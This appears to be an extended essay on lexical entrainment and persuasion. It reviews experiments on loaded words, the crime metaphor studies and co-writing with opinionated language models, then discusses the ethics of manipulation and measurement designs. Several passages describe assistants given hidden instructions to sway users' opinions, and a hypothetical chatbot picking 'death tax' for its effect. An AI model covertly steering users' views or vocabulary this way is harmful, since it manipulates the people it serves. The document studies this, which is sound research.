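Adopting a term has an effect of its own only if using it changes what the person thinks. Most experiments test the effect of hearing or reading a term rather than using it.

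### A verb in a question

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident and answered questions, one of which asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Nine students saw that verb, and the others saw one of four alternatives. The average estimate was 31.8 mph with "contacted", 34.0 with "hit", 38.1 with "bumped", 39.3 with "collided" and 40.8 with "smashed".

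The students were poor judges of speed. On average, they estimated 37.7 mph for a staged crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph. So they may have treated the verb as a clue from someone who knew more about the accident.

The verb might have changed the students' speed estimates without changing their memories of the crash. A student unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 mph, for example, could choose 40 after reading "smashed". Loftus and Palmer therefore showed another film to 150 students. They asked a third of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked a third the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed.

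Perhaps "smashed" just led students to a higher estimate, and they later inferred the glass from the speed. To check, Loftus and Palmer compared students who had given similar estimates:

| Said they saw glass, by speed estimate | 1–5 mph | 6–10 mph | 11–15 mph | 16–20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Smashed" | 9% | 27% | 41% | 62% |
| "Hit" | 6% | 9% | 25% | 50% |

The gap between the rows averages 12 percentage points, compared with 18 when speed is ignored. The speed estimates therefore seem to account for about a third of the verb's effect, though this figure is rough because the 100 students were spread over eight cells.

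A similar comparison could show whether using a word accounts for a change of opinion. This experiment can't show that, because the students described the accident before they read the verb and then answered only with a number or a tick. The effect of the verb is also somewhat disputed. *Language in the Legal Process* (Danet, 1980), a review of research on language and law, cites a 1978 study by Read and colleagues as contrary evidence.

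### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor might influence what people think more than a verb does, since it can suggest what to do about a problem. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested this in *Metaphors We Think With*, using a report about crime in the city of Addison. According to Poetry Foundation's *Context, Baby* (2011), 482 students read the report, which described crime either as a "wild beast preying on the city" or as a "virus infecting the city". Those who read about a beast were more likely to propose more police and prisons, while those who read about a virus were more likely to propose social reforms.

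The metaphors influenced people's choices more than whether they were Democrats or Republicans. Few people seemed to notice this influence, and people tended to cite the numbers in the report as the reason for their choice.

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), participants chose from a list of solutions instead of writing their own. Steen and colleagues (2014) then ran four experiments with these materials and found no effect of the metaphor. Both teams sorted the solutions into enforcement and reform.

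Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with three new surveys of how people understood the materials and two new experiments. They found that opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, but that people who read about crime as a beast still favoured enforcement more. The shift could matter because a metaphor can change fewer choices if most people already lean the same way. This defence is reasonable, but it means the effect depends on public opinion and the list of options. The effect is too dependent on these conditions to support a general rule that loaded terms change minds.

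These experiments compare people by the words they read rather than the words they used. In the version where participants chose from a list, they could choose more police without writing "beast".

### "Baby", "fetus" and "subject"

Speakers sometimes refuse a term because accepting it would concede the argument. Danet describes the trial of Kenneth Edelin, a Boston doctor charged with manslaughter in the 1970s after a late abortion. The indictment, quoted in Time's *New Attack on Abortion*, accused him of killing "a certain person" and referred to a "male child" and a "baby boy". His lawyer argued that there could have been no killing because the fetus was not a "person" or a "baby". Adopting "baby" for convenience, as a tangram player adopts "the ice skater", would have undermined the lawyer's case.

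The two sides also chose their words carefully when describing the operation. The defence said that "Dr. Edelin performed the hysterotomy", while the prosecutor said that "this particular defendant opened up the female patient".

The two sides did share one term, because the prosecutor agreed to call the fetus the "subject" during the trial to make communication easier. In his closing speech, he showed the jurors a photograph, asked, "Is this a subject? Is this just a specimen?" and told them the fetus was an independent human being. A count of shared words would have recorded "subject" as a success, although neither side had moved towards the other's view. The prosecutor had accepted the word only as a label, much as partners do in a conceptual pact, and he dropped it when it no longer suited him.

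The lawyers had some reason to think the words mattered. Researchers writing in In-Mind, a psychology magazine, report that people see a "foetus" as lacking human traits compared with a "child". But the two words normally refer to different stages of development, so people may be responding to that difference in meaning and not only to the framing.

Danet analyzed what the lawyers said, not its effect on the jurors. The jury convicted Edelin, and a higher court later overturned the verdict, but nobody can rerun the trial with "fetus" in the indictment to see whether the jury would have decided differently. The case is better evidence that word choice can reveal a position the speaker already holds or is paid to defend.

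### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Language models allow a closer test, because software can record which words a model suggests and which a person accepts. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested the next words whenever they paused. For half of this group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word with the tab key.

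The assistants roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported their side. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of participants with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The effect on the survey answers was about 0.2 standard deviations for each assistant, less than half the effect on the essays (0.5). Participants' writing therefore changed more than their stated opinions, which is a reason not to treat the text as a direct measure of what they believed.

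According to the logs, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggested text. But Jakesch and colleagues do not report whether people who accepted more text changed their opinions more, and they say they cannot determine how the persuasion worked.

Such a correlation would be hard to interpret anyway, because participants who seemed to agree with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end of the study what they had thought beforehand, and the assistant had slightly affected those answers too.

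Accepted text is also a poor measure of lexical entrainment. Pressing tab inserts the model's words without the writer having to recall or choose any of them. And if a writer reads "misinformation" in a suggestion, ignores the suggestion and types the word herself two sentences later, she has adopted it, but a count of accepted text misses this. The published logs record both the suggestions and the typing, so researchers could look for such cases.

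### What writers take from text they reject

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, reanalysed 1,291 of these sessions to see which ideas had passed from the assistant to the essays. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The more suggestions a person saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even not counting the suggested text they accepted.

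That last relationship could partly reflect reverse causation. The assistant continued whatever a person had written, so someone already writing about bullying would see more suggestions about it. The difference between the two assistants is more reliable evidence, because participants did not choose which one they got.

Bhat and colleagues tracked topics, not words, but they also interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant. The interviews show that writers can adopt an assistant's words and ideas separately. One writer said of the edited suggestions, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Another kept the suggested sentence "overall, social media is good for society" except for "overall", the word that made the claim stronger, because the writer was unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Two others disagreed with their assistant and wrote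 arguments against its points. In such cases, high vocabulary overlap could be a sign of resistance.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments of this kind by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. Those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a smaller effect.

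In the second experiment, the researchers fixed a weakness of the 2023 study by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not move. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

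About 30 percent of the participants with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too. These participants chose not to accept, so they were not a random group. If they mostly disagreed with the assistant, as the 2023 results suggest, they should have ended up further from its view than the average person, which makes their shift more striking. The shift is good evidence that a model can persuade people who don't insert its text. It doesn't show that they avoided the model's words, because they could have typed some of them themselves.

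Williams-Ceci told Dolan that mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough, but also that the effect had something to do with people writing in a more biased way. Both could be true if people who rejected the suggestions still wrote more biased essays in their own words. She offers three possible explanations for how writing could change an attitude:

- **Cognitive dissonance:** people adjust their stated attitude to match what they have written.
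- **Self-perception:** people infer what they think from what they have written.
- **Biased scanning:** writing on one side of an issue makes the arguments for that side easier to recall.

All three explanations concern the position a person writes down, and none requires her to share the model's vocabulary. Someone who writes "exams keep schools honest" after reading about "accountability" could persuade herself just as well as someone who copies "accountability". The assistant had a greater effect than the list, which fits these explanations. But unlike the list, the assistant presented its arguments in the middle of the writing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using the arguments.

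### Persuasion and shared words can occur separately

An AI can change people's answers without giving them any new words to adopt. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, the only two answers the experimenters allowed, and then saw an AI's answer to the same question. They changed their answer on 33 percent of trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent where it agreed.

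*Mind the Style* (2026) studied chatbots with different communication styles. Measures such as message length and overlap in positive words showed no clear sign that users had adopted the chatbot's style, though some narrower features, such as pronouns, did converge. The results suggest that a chatbot's style may affect how people rate the communication without changing how they write.

The reverse also happens, as with "subject" in the Edelin trial and "the white coat" in Zhang and Cai's experiment. In the experiment with the "AI Puzzle Master", the teams that adopted the fewest of the assistant's names agreed most about how their team worked. A researcher who sees only a transcript therefore cannot infer from an adopted term that the user changed her opinion, or rule out a change because she kept her own words.

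### The missing test

No published study seems to have tested whether chatbots change people's opinions partly by getting them to adopt the chatbot's words. Persuasion researchers know the theories of convergence. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of opinion change in open conversations in Hebrew, cites both Pickering and Garrod's theory and communication accommodation theory. Testing the link would require an experiment that measures a person's words and opinions together and separates cause from effect.

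It would not be enough to check whether people who adopt a term hold the matching opinion. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot that says "death tax". Half of them already oppose the tax, and nobody changes their mind. If 60 percent of opponents adopt the term but only 20 percent of supporters do:

| | Oppose the tax | Support the tax | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted "death tax" | 30 | 10 | 75% |
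| Did not adopt it | 20 | 40 | 33% |

Adopting the term predicts opinion very well here, even though the chatbot has persuaded no one. Asking for opinions before the conversation as well as after it would show this, because nobody's answer would have changed. If some answers had changed, though, the comparison couldn't rule out that the chatbot's arguments changed those people's minds and that they adopted the term as a result.

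To isolate the effect of using the term, researchers would have to change how often people use it while keeping what they hear the same. Brennan's open and embedded corrections suggest a way to do this. The chatbot would give everyone the same arguments and say "death tax" equally often. When a user typed "estate tax", it would openly query the name with a random half of users and simply go on saying "death tax" with the others. The effect of using the term would then be:

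*effect of using the term = difference in opinion change ÷ difference in adoption*

If adoption differed between the two groups by 57 percentage points, as in Brennan's text experiment, and the openly corrected group turned against the tax by 0.10 points more on a five-point scale, the effect would be 0.10 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.18 points for each person who adopted the term because of the correction. If only hearing the term matters, the two groups should change equally.

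The calculation assumes that an open correction affects opinions only by getting people to use the term. It could also annoy them, or make them notice that the name is loaded. People would probably also resist "death tax" more than Brennan's users resisted "school", so the difference in adoption might be small and the estimate imprecise. A second version in which the chatbot says "estate tax" and corrects people who type "death tax" would help, because annoyance should push opinions away from the chatbot's side in both versions. Asking users for their views several times during the conversation would also show whether they turn against the tax before or after they first call it a "death tax".

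## When shared vocabulary counts as influence

An experiment of this kind could show that saying "death tax" turns people against the tax. It could not show whether anyone should worry about that, because people also change their minds when a teacher gives them a better word for something. Getting from an adopted word to a worrying influence takes five premises:

1. The model caused the person to adopt the term.
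2. The person goes on using the term when it no longer helps them coordinate with the model.
3. The term favours one way of seeing the matter.
4. The person did not weigh the term, or would reject it on reflection.
5. Words flow mainly one way, from a few sources to many people.

Influence in the minimal sense requires only the first premise. The other four are meant to identify the influence that matters. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 percent sure that all five are true.

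### Objections to the premises

People often repeat a model's word because the topic calls for it, or because the word was already spreading. Random assignment can rule out these explanations for groups of people but not for any one person. After the puzzles in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, participants used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. So out of every 58 who said "mug" after talking to a chatbot that said "mug", up to 23 might have said it even if the chatbot had said "cup", and nobody can tell which 23. This uncertainty hardly matters to someone worried about a whole population, since at least 35 of the 58 said "mug" because of the chatbot, but it means that a single transcript can't prove influence.

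The evidence for persistence is limited, given the three-minute test and the later decline of "delve". Persistence is also not necessarily a bad sign, because people keep words they are glad to have learned. The premise serves only to exclude words that people use just to get along with a chatbot. It may be too strict even for that, since a user who accepts a chatbot's word for her partner's behaviour might leave him that evening and never use the word again.

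The third premise has to compare a term with its rivals, because arguably every term favours some way of seeing things. "Estate tax" brings large estates to mind, and "death tax" brings funerals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate. Both descriptions state the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. A term is slanted in this sense if replacing it with a rival that fits the facts equally well would change people's answers. The experiments on metaphors and writing assistants suggest that what people read can sometimes have this effect, but nobody has shown it for the terms people use themselves.

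The first half of the fourth premise, about taking up a word without reflection, is weak. People weigh very few of their words, and if taking one up without reflection were objectionable, learning to talk would be too. The premise must therefore rest on its second half, about what the person would reject. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) similarly holds that autonomous people must be able to reflect on their motives and endorse them, but need not do so each time they act.

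Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, raise a problem for any test of this kind. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people free themselves from social expectations. Cordula uses it, stops seeing several old friends, takes up triathlon training and wholeheartedly endorses her new life. They think the app has manipulated her even though she is autonomous. They add that one can always ask how she came to endorse her choices, then where those grounds came from, and so on without end. The problem is worse for vocabulary because people reflect in words. A user who has learned to describe her relationship in a chatbot's terms may use the same terms to ask herself whether they fit.

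Someone could tell her where she got the term, show her the alternatives and when each would fit, and see whether she keeps it. This doesn't require her to have a standpoint that nobody has influenced. Yakura's experiment did part of this by showing participants both words for their final choice. But the researchers had not told them what the chatbot was doing, so the result does not show which word they would have preferred had they known.

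The fifth premise seems to conflict with Blevins's finding that ChatGPT converges on its users more than they converge on it. Both can be true, because the users all move towards the same words, while ChatGPT moves towards different words with each user. The premise also isn't needed to justify concern about influence on one person, since a domineering friend can harm a single listener with a loaded word.

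### The benign view

Two people who call the same thing by different names have to keep translating. A shared term saves them both the effort, and it makes little difference which of them proposed it. People learn most of their words from other people, and probably can't say where they got most of them. Someone who picks up a precise word from a model has gained something, even if she can't say where she got it.

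Printed books and broadcasts spread the vocabulary of a few people to many others long before chatbots existed, and inventions from the telephone to the search engine brought new words with them. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, "prompt" became more common after 2022 because people needed to talk about something new they were doing. Speakers can also drop a word if it starts to sound pretentious or mechanical, as many seem to have done with "delve".

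Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study how models could reduce variety in writing, but they also accept that shared conventions can make writing clearer and reduce errors, which supports the benign view. That view is most convincing for words like "mug" and "prompt", and less convincing for a loaded term that a user never thinks about, because she can't come to dislike the term and drop it without thinking about it.

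### The worried view

A voter who hears a politician say "death tax" knows who is speaking and what he wants, and can discount the phrase accordingly. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people have fewer such cues with a chatbot, which speaks to everyone in the same articulate, authoritative voice. Only 3 percent of their participants noticed how the chatbot was using words, and most of those attributed it to regional or stylistic differences. If a chatbot can influence people's use of the word "mug" without their noticing, it might also pass on more consequential associations and habits of thought.

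A few companies set the vocabulary that hundreds of millions of people read. As those people's speech and writing change, developers have less language unaffected by earlier models to use in training new ones.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, is most concerned about the words people use to work out what they need and want. When two people talk, each can challenge the other's words and expect a sincere answer. Monti argues that a chatbot cannot do this because it has no experience or social ties to back up its claims. Its influence on the user is therefore not reciprocal. If someone used models to spread a particular moral vocabulary through public debate, this could create a new form of domination through what Monti calls "linguistic value capture".

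Thejaswi and colleagues work out mathematically how variety could shrink. They represent each writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as how often the writer says "cup" rather than "mug". In one version of their model, writers settle at a compromise between the style they prefer and the model's:

*long-run style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style*

Here λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose Anna prefers "cup" 90 percent of the time, Ben prefers it 20 percent of the time, and the model uses it 10 percent of the time. If λ is 0.5 for both, Anna ends up at 50 percent and Ben at 15. The gap between them halves, from 70 percentage points to 35.

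The gap would not recover even if the company kept retraining the model on what Anna and Ben write. With equal weight on each of them, the model would drift to 55 percent, Anna to 72.5 and Ben to 37.5. The model would be closer to its users, but the gap between Anna and Ben would still be 35 points.

Writers may also conform more than is good for them as a group. Standard wording can benefit a writer by making a text easier to read and pleasing reviewers. Part of the loss falls on other people, who would have valued a distinctive voice, so writers have too little reason to consider it. Thejaswi and colleagues show that the resulting loss can be very large if people value distinctiveness highly enough. But this result comes from equations and simulated writers, and it concerns style, not ideas. How far real people conform is an open question.

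Their analysis also suggests a remedy, since a model that adapts to each user can keep writers distinct. But Susser and colleagues warn that personalisation depends on detailed knowledge of each user, which can reveal weaknesses to exploit. A chatbot that learned Anna's vocabulary well enough to preserve it would also have learned which words influence her.

### Whether unnoticed adoption is manipulation

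A model does not necessarily manipulate people when they take up its words without noticing. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying.

When a user picks up "mug" from an ordinary chatbot, the influence meets little of this definition. No one at the company meant users to say it, and choosing between "mug" and "cup" is barely a decision. The influence isn't clearly hidden either, because if the user wonders why she typed "mug", she can scroll up and see that the chatbot said it first. If she said "mug" to a colleague a week later, she would find the source harder to trace, so an influence can become more hidden with time. Yakura's experiment came closer to the definition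 because the researchers intended the effect and concealed it, though the stakes were just as low.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. It could be the outcome the manipulator wants, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If hiding the last were enough, any influence from unlabeled AI text would be manipulation.

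In an earlier paper, *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Klenk argues that an influence can be hidden without being manipulative and manipulative without being hidden. A patient may pay no attention to what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk's example of manipulation that isn't hidden is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans for children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, but they still make her doubt her choice.

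Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim noticed it. A company that had its chatbot say "death tax" to turn people against the tax would then be manipulating only the users who didn't notice. The natural remedy would be to educate users rather than change the chatbot.

Klenk's own account is instead based on the manipulator's aims and attitude. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and do not care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* uses "indifference" because "careless" suggested someone lazy rather than scheming. On this account, the company with the "death tax" chatbot manipulates all its users if it picked the phrase for its effect and does not care whether it shows them a reason to oppose the tax. Training that rewards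 "delve" because raters like it is not manipulation, as long as nobody is trying to change how users talk or think. A company that trained its model to use certain words more because they kept people chatting would be a harder case, since it would be trying to change users' behaviour.

Klenk's account of manipulation is broad enough to include parents who get a small child to do something without giving reasons. Klenk accepts that much of this manipulation is permissible, so calling something manipulation does not by itself show that it is wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires someone to influence a person's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Unnoticed adoption of vocabulary does not meet that definition either.

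A developer who chose "death tax" for its effect on voters can't excuse the choice by saying that the model has to call the tax something, so users will pick up one slanted word or another. That defence does excuse a developer who never thought about the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle changes in how someone presents a choice, with the example of a packed subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival out of the door and make him late for a job interview.

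People can adopt a word without noticing and without anyone manipulating them. The worried view can still hold, because most of it does not depend on manipulation. Vocabulary can become less varied without anyone intending it, and a company can have too much power over public vocabulary even if it has not misused that power.

### Five cases

| | Caused by the model? | Outlasts the chat? | Slanted? | Unweighed, or rejected on reflection? | Mainly one-way? |
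|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mug" for "cup" | Yes, on average | For at least three minutes | No | Unweighed, but harmless | In the experiment |
| "Confounder" from a tutor | Perhaps only sooner | Ideally | Yes, usefully | No, if the tutor explains it | Yes |
| Phrases in a new language | Partly | Untested | Rarely | Seldom | Mostly |
| "Gaslighting" for a partner's behaviour | If the chatbot said it first | Probably | Strongly | Often | Possibly |
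| "Death tax", repeated to reject it | The wording, yes | No | Yes, but not accepted | Weighed and rejected | No |

"Mug" is influence in the minimal sense and hardly more. Even the one-way flow came from the chatbot's hidden instructions.

A confounder affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Hot weather, for example, raises both ice cream sales and drownings. A student who learns the word "confounder" from an AI tutor starts to look at correlations differently, so the term favours one way of seeing them. But she can check that way of seeing against examples, and she would probably endorse it. It is less clear that the tutor caused the change, because her lecturer might have taught her the word a week later. In that case, the tutor only affected when she learned it. All of the five premises except the fourth could come close to holding here, and the failure of the fourth is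 enough to make this education.

Language learners are even further from entrainment in the strict sense, because a learner who doesn't know the German for "rug" has no other German word to use instead. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, 78 university students of German compared two versions of a haunted-house scene, once with a classmate and once by voice with an AI. They also described the pictures alone, which gave the researchers a record of words the students already used. The researchers measured only reuse during the session, so they write that students "adopted" new words rather than learned them. A student looking at a picture of a rug might also have remembered *Teppich* without help.

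The clearest difference was in grammar. After adjusting for how much each side said, students repeated about three more of their partner's patterns, such as *mit dem Hund* ("with the dog"), shortly after the partner used them when talking with the AI than when talking with a classmate. Their grammar was about equally accurate with both partners. For these students, the purpose of the exercise would be to retain the patterns, and a test some weeks later would show whether they had. About a third of those surveyed said they had learned new vocabulary.

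Learners have reason to be cautious about borrowing a model's wording, because they cannot easily hear when a phrase sounds stilted and may keep wording they would otherwise reject. Yakura and colleagues point out that models help non-native speakers with formal English, but that words like "delve" may now expose them to a new stigma. The learners of German also spoke for 37 percent of the session with the AI, compared with 48 percent with a classmate, so they had less chance to try out their own words.

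The case of the partner is the most serious. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her boyfriend denies having promised to visit her parents, and the chatbot calls this "gaslighting", which means making people doubt their own judgement. He may have forgotten, but the word implies that he is manipulating her, and the chatbot has heard only her side. If she repeats the word to her friends, they will hear an account that already assumes manipulation.

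All five premises could hold here, but none is certain. She may have typed the word first, in which case the chatbot only agreed with her. People also used the word widely before chatbots did. The label may even be right, and if so, it could help her see something she had been unable to name. One way to test whether she has weighed the label is to ask what she would expect him to say or do if he had just forgotten. If she has no answer, she has accepted a conclusion as well as a word.

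Finally, a user might write, "Don't call it a death tax. Nobody pays it for dying." She would not have typed the phrase if the chatbot hadn't used it, so the chatbot has influenced her wording in the minimal sense. But she is quoting the term to reject it, and she has plainly thought about it. If she argues the point for ten messages, a program that counts shared words could rank her among the users who imitate the chatbot most closely.

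## How asymmetric entrainment could be measured at scale

Asymmetric entrainment can mean that one partner adopts more of the other's terms, keeps them longer, or passes them to more people. These need separate measures because a user and a chatbot can rank differently on each. Suppose a chatbot adopts ten of a user's words in one afternoon, while the user adopts only "mug" from the chatbot. The chatbot has adopted more, but if it starts its next chat with no memory of those words and the user still says "mug" a month later, the user has kept more. If the chatbot also says "mug" to a million other people, its one word reaches more people than the user's ten.

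To compare adoption, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues subtract one partner's turn-level convergence from the other's:

*influence of A on B = convergence of B on A − convergence of A on B*

One study of Twitter reports that most pairs were unbalanced, but its test compared the higher of each pair's two convergence scores with the lower. Two noisy scores are almost never equal, so the higher would exceed the lower on average even if both partners converged to the same degree. A fairer test would split each pair's conversations in half and check whether the same partner scores higher in both halves.

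Researchers also need a rule for who introduced a term. *Lexical Entrainment for Conversational Systems* (Shi, Sen and Lipani, 2023) counts a term as shared once both speakers have used it, and treats whoever used it first as its initiator. In one of the paper's booking dialogues, a user asks for "the reference number" and the agent replies with "your reference number". The paper treats this as the agent entraining to the user, since the agent could have said "confirmation number". But the agent had already said "reference number" nine turns before the user did, so by the paper's own rule the agent was the initiator. Even the order of use can mislead, because an agent who says "reference number" to everyone hasn't adopted it from a user who happens to say it first.

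### An influence network from transcripts

Guo, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *The Bayesian Echo Chamber*, built a statistical model of group discussion in which each word a person says raises the chance that others will say it later. The expected share of word *v* in speaker *p*'s next turn is proportional to:

*β(p, v) + Σ ρ(q→p) × ψ(q, v)*

Here β is how much *p* uses the word anyway, and the sum runs over all the other speakers *q*. The weight ρ is how strongly *q*'s words carry over to *p*, and ψ is a count of *q*'s earlier uses of the word that fades with time:

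*ψ(q, v) = Σ (times q said v in a turn) × e^(−time since that turn ÷ τ(p))*

The larger τ is, the longer *p* keeps responding to a word. The model estimates all these quantities from a transcript, and the weights form a network with an arrow from each speaker to every other.

Suppose a user's own habits give "cup" a weight of 8 and "mug" a weight of 2, so that the user says "mug" 20 percent of the time. A chatbot has just said "mug" ten times, and ρ is 0.5. This adds 5 to "mug" and raises its share to 7 out of 15, or 47 percent. If the chatbot never repeats the word, the share falls to 32 percent after a time τ and to 22 percent after three times as long. (These numbers are invented and ignore all other words.)

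Guo and colleagues fitted the model to several transcripts, using the 600 most frequent words in each. In a Supreme Court case about a ban on handguns, the lawyer who argued first had the most influence. The researchers had expected this, because the first speaker sets the language for the rest of the hearing. An older model based only on who speaks after whom instead showed the justices influencing the lawyers.

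In the film *12 Angry Men*, Juror 8 and Juror 3 were among the jurors with the highest influence weights. Juror 8 at first casts the only vote for "not guilty" and finally wins everyone over, while Juror 3 holds out against him the longest but loses the argument. A high weight therefore seems to identify people whose words dominate the discussion, whether or not they persuade anyone.

Guo and colleagues also analysed 32 meetings of the committee that sets US monetary policy, held between 2006 and 2008. As the committee moved from raising interest rates to cutting them, two members who favoured higher rates lost influence in the network, and an ally of the chairman who favoured lower rates gained influence. This result is plausible, but they had no independent record of influence to compare it with.

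The model predicted the last part of each transcript better than a version with all the weights set to zero. It also did better than a model of changing topics, though sometimes only slightly. So earlier speakers' words help predict later ones. That could happen even if no one adopted a word from anyone else, because everyone in a hearing about handguns will say "handgun".

A researcher could fit the same model to chats, with one weight from the user to the chatbot and one in the other direction. But doubling a speaker's β along with every weight that points to that speaker leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of the weights therefore depends partly on the researcher's prior assumptions, and a weight of 0.5 towards the user may not mean the same as 0.5 towards the chatbot. It would be safer to compare what share of each side's predicted words comes from the other side. The fading term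 could in principle measure who keeps using words longer, but only if the transcripts cover the same people across conversations.

### What statistical controls leave out

Regression can remove some of the simpler distortions. Ananthasubramaniam, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities*, studied 2.3 million two-person conversations on Reddit with this equation:

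*style of reply = β₀ + β₁ × (style of previous comment) + β₂ × (its length) + β₃ × (length of reply) + β₄ × (replies so far) + (usual level in that forum)*

The coefficient β₁ measures convergence between comments of similar length at similar points in a conversation. It was positive for both function words and formality. People matched function words more when they replied quickly and formality more when they replied slowly. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues suggest that matching function words is automatic and matching formality is more deliberate.

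When Xu and colleagues controlled for the length of the previous turn, the effect of power in the Supreme Court reversed, and its estimated coefficient fell from 0.078 to −0.103.

For a chat log, a researcher could fit the equation once to users' replies and once to the model's, then compare the two values of β₁. Topic would still distort both values, even between turns of equal length, as it did with "purchase" in the shopping example. On Reddit, the equation's forum term absorbs part of this effect, but chat logs aren't sorted into forums. *Mind the Style* found the strongest link between a chatbot's language and its users' in work-related vocabulary, and a shared topic could easily produce that link.

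A shared topic may affect the two directions of entrainment unequally, so a difference between them need not be due to influence. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows the problem among friends. If Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does, Joey may have inspired him, or a shared love of thrills may have led them to become friends and to jump. If nobody has measured the love of thrills, observation cannot separate these explanations without strong assumptions. Shalizi and Thomas also simulated a network in which nobody influenced anyone, and found that the coefficients could still differ by direction. This can happen when the people on one side of a tie differ systematically from those on the other, and the effect of the hidden trait on behaviour varies with the trait's level. Users and chatbots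 differ systematically in almost every respect, so a gap between their coefficients is weak evidence of influence.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that two people with a social tie often share surroundings that affect them both, and that researchers rarely have data rich enough to control for everything that brought them together.

Matching can account for more differences between people than a few controls can. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied people on the social network Bluesky who began to engage with one of three feeds, including one for science. It matched them with similar users who never engaged with that feed, using about 520 measures of their earlier posting, including frequent phrases. The writing of those who engaged moved closer to the feed's. But users counted as exposed from the first time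 they liked, shared or otherwise responded to a post in the feed. Someone who starts a science degree in March may begin both to like science posts and to write more like a scientist that month, and nothing in their February posts would show this. Similarly, a new job could lead someone both to start using a chatbot and to write differently.

An outside event can sometimes substitute for random assignment. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rainfall, which changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and also of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. A similar study of vocabulary could use the day a company's model stops saying "delve" because of an update. Researchers would compare that company's users with another company's users before and after the update. But an update usually changes many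 of a model's habits at once, so it would be hard to trace an effect to one word.

### Assigning the words at random

The design that follows is a proposal, put together from methods that researchers have already used separately. Yakura's experiment assigned synonyms at random, but tested people after three minutes. Riedl and colleagues assigned a style at random and then recorded people talking to an interviewer. The proposal combines the two and follows people for longer:

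1. Consenting users chat through an interface that the researchers control. In the first week, the chatbot avoids both words in each pair, such as "mug" and "cup", while software records which one each user prefers.
2. For each user and each pair, the software picks one word at random. For the next four weeks, the chatbot uses that word wherever it fits and never uses the other. Anna's chatbot might say "mug" and "repair", and Ben's "cup" and "repair".
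3. The chatbot then goes back to avoiding both words. If it didn't, a user who typed "mug" in the tenth week might only be repeating what the chatbot had said that morning.
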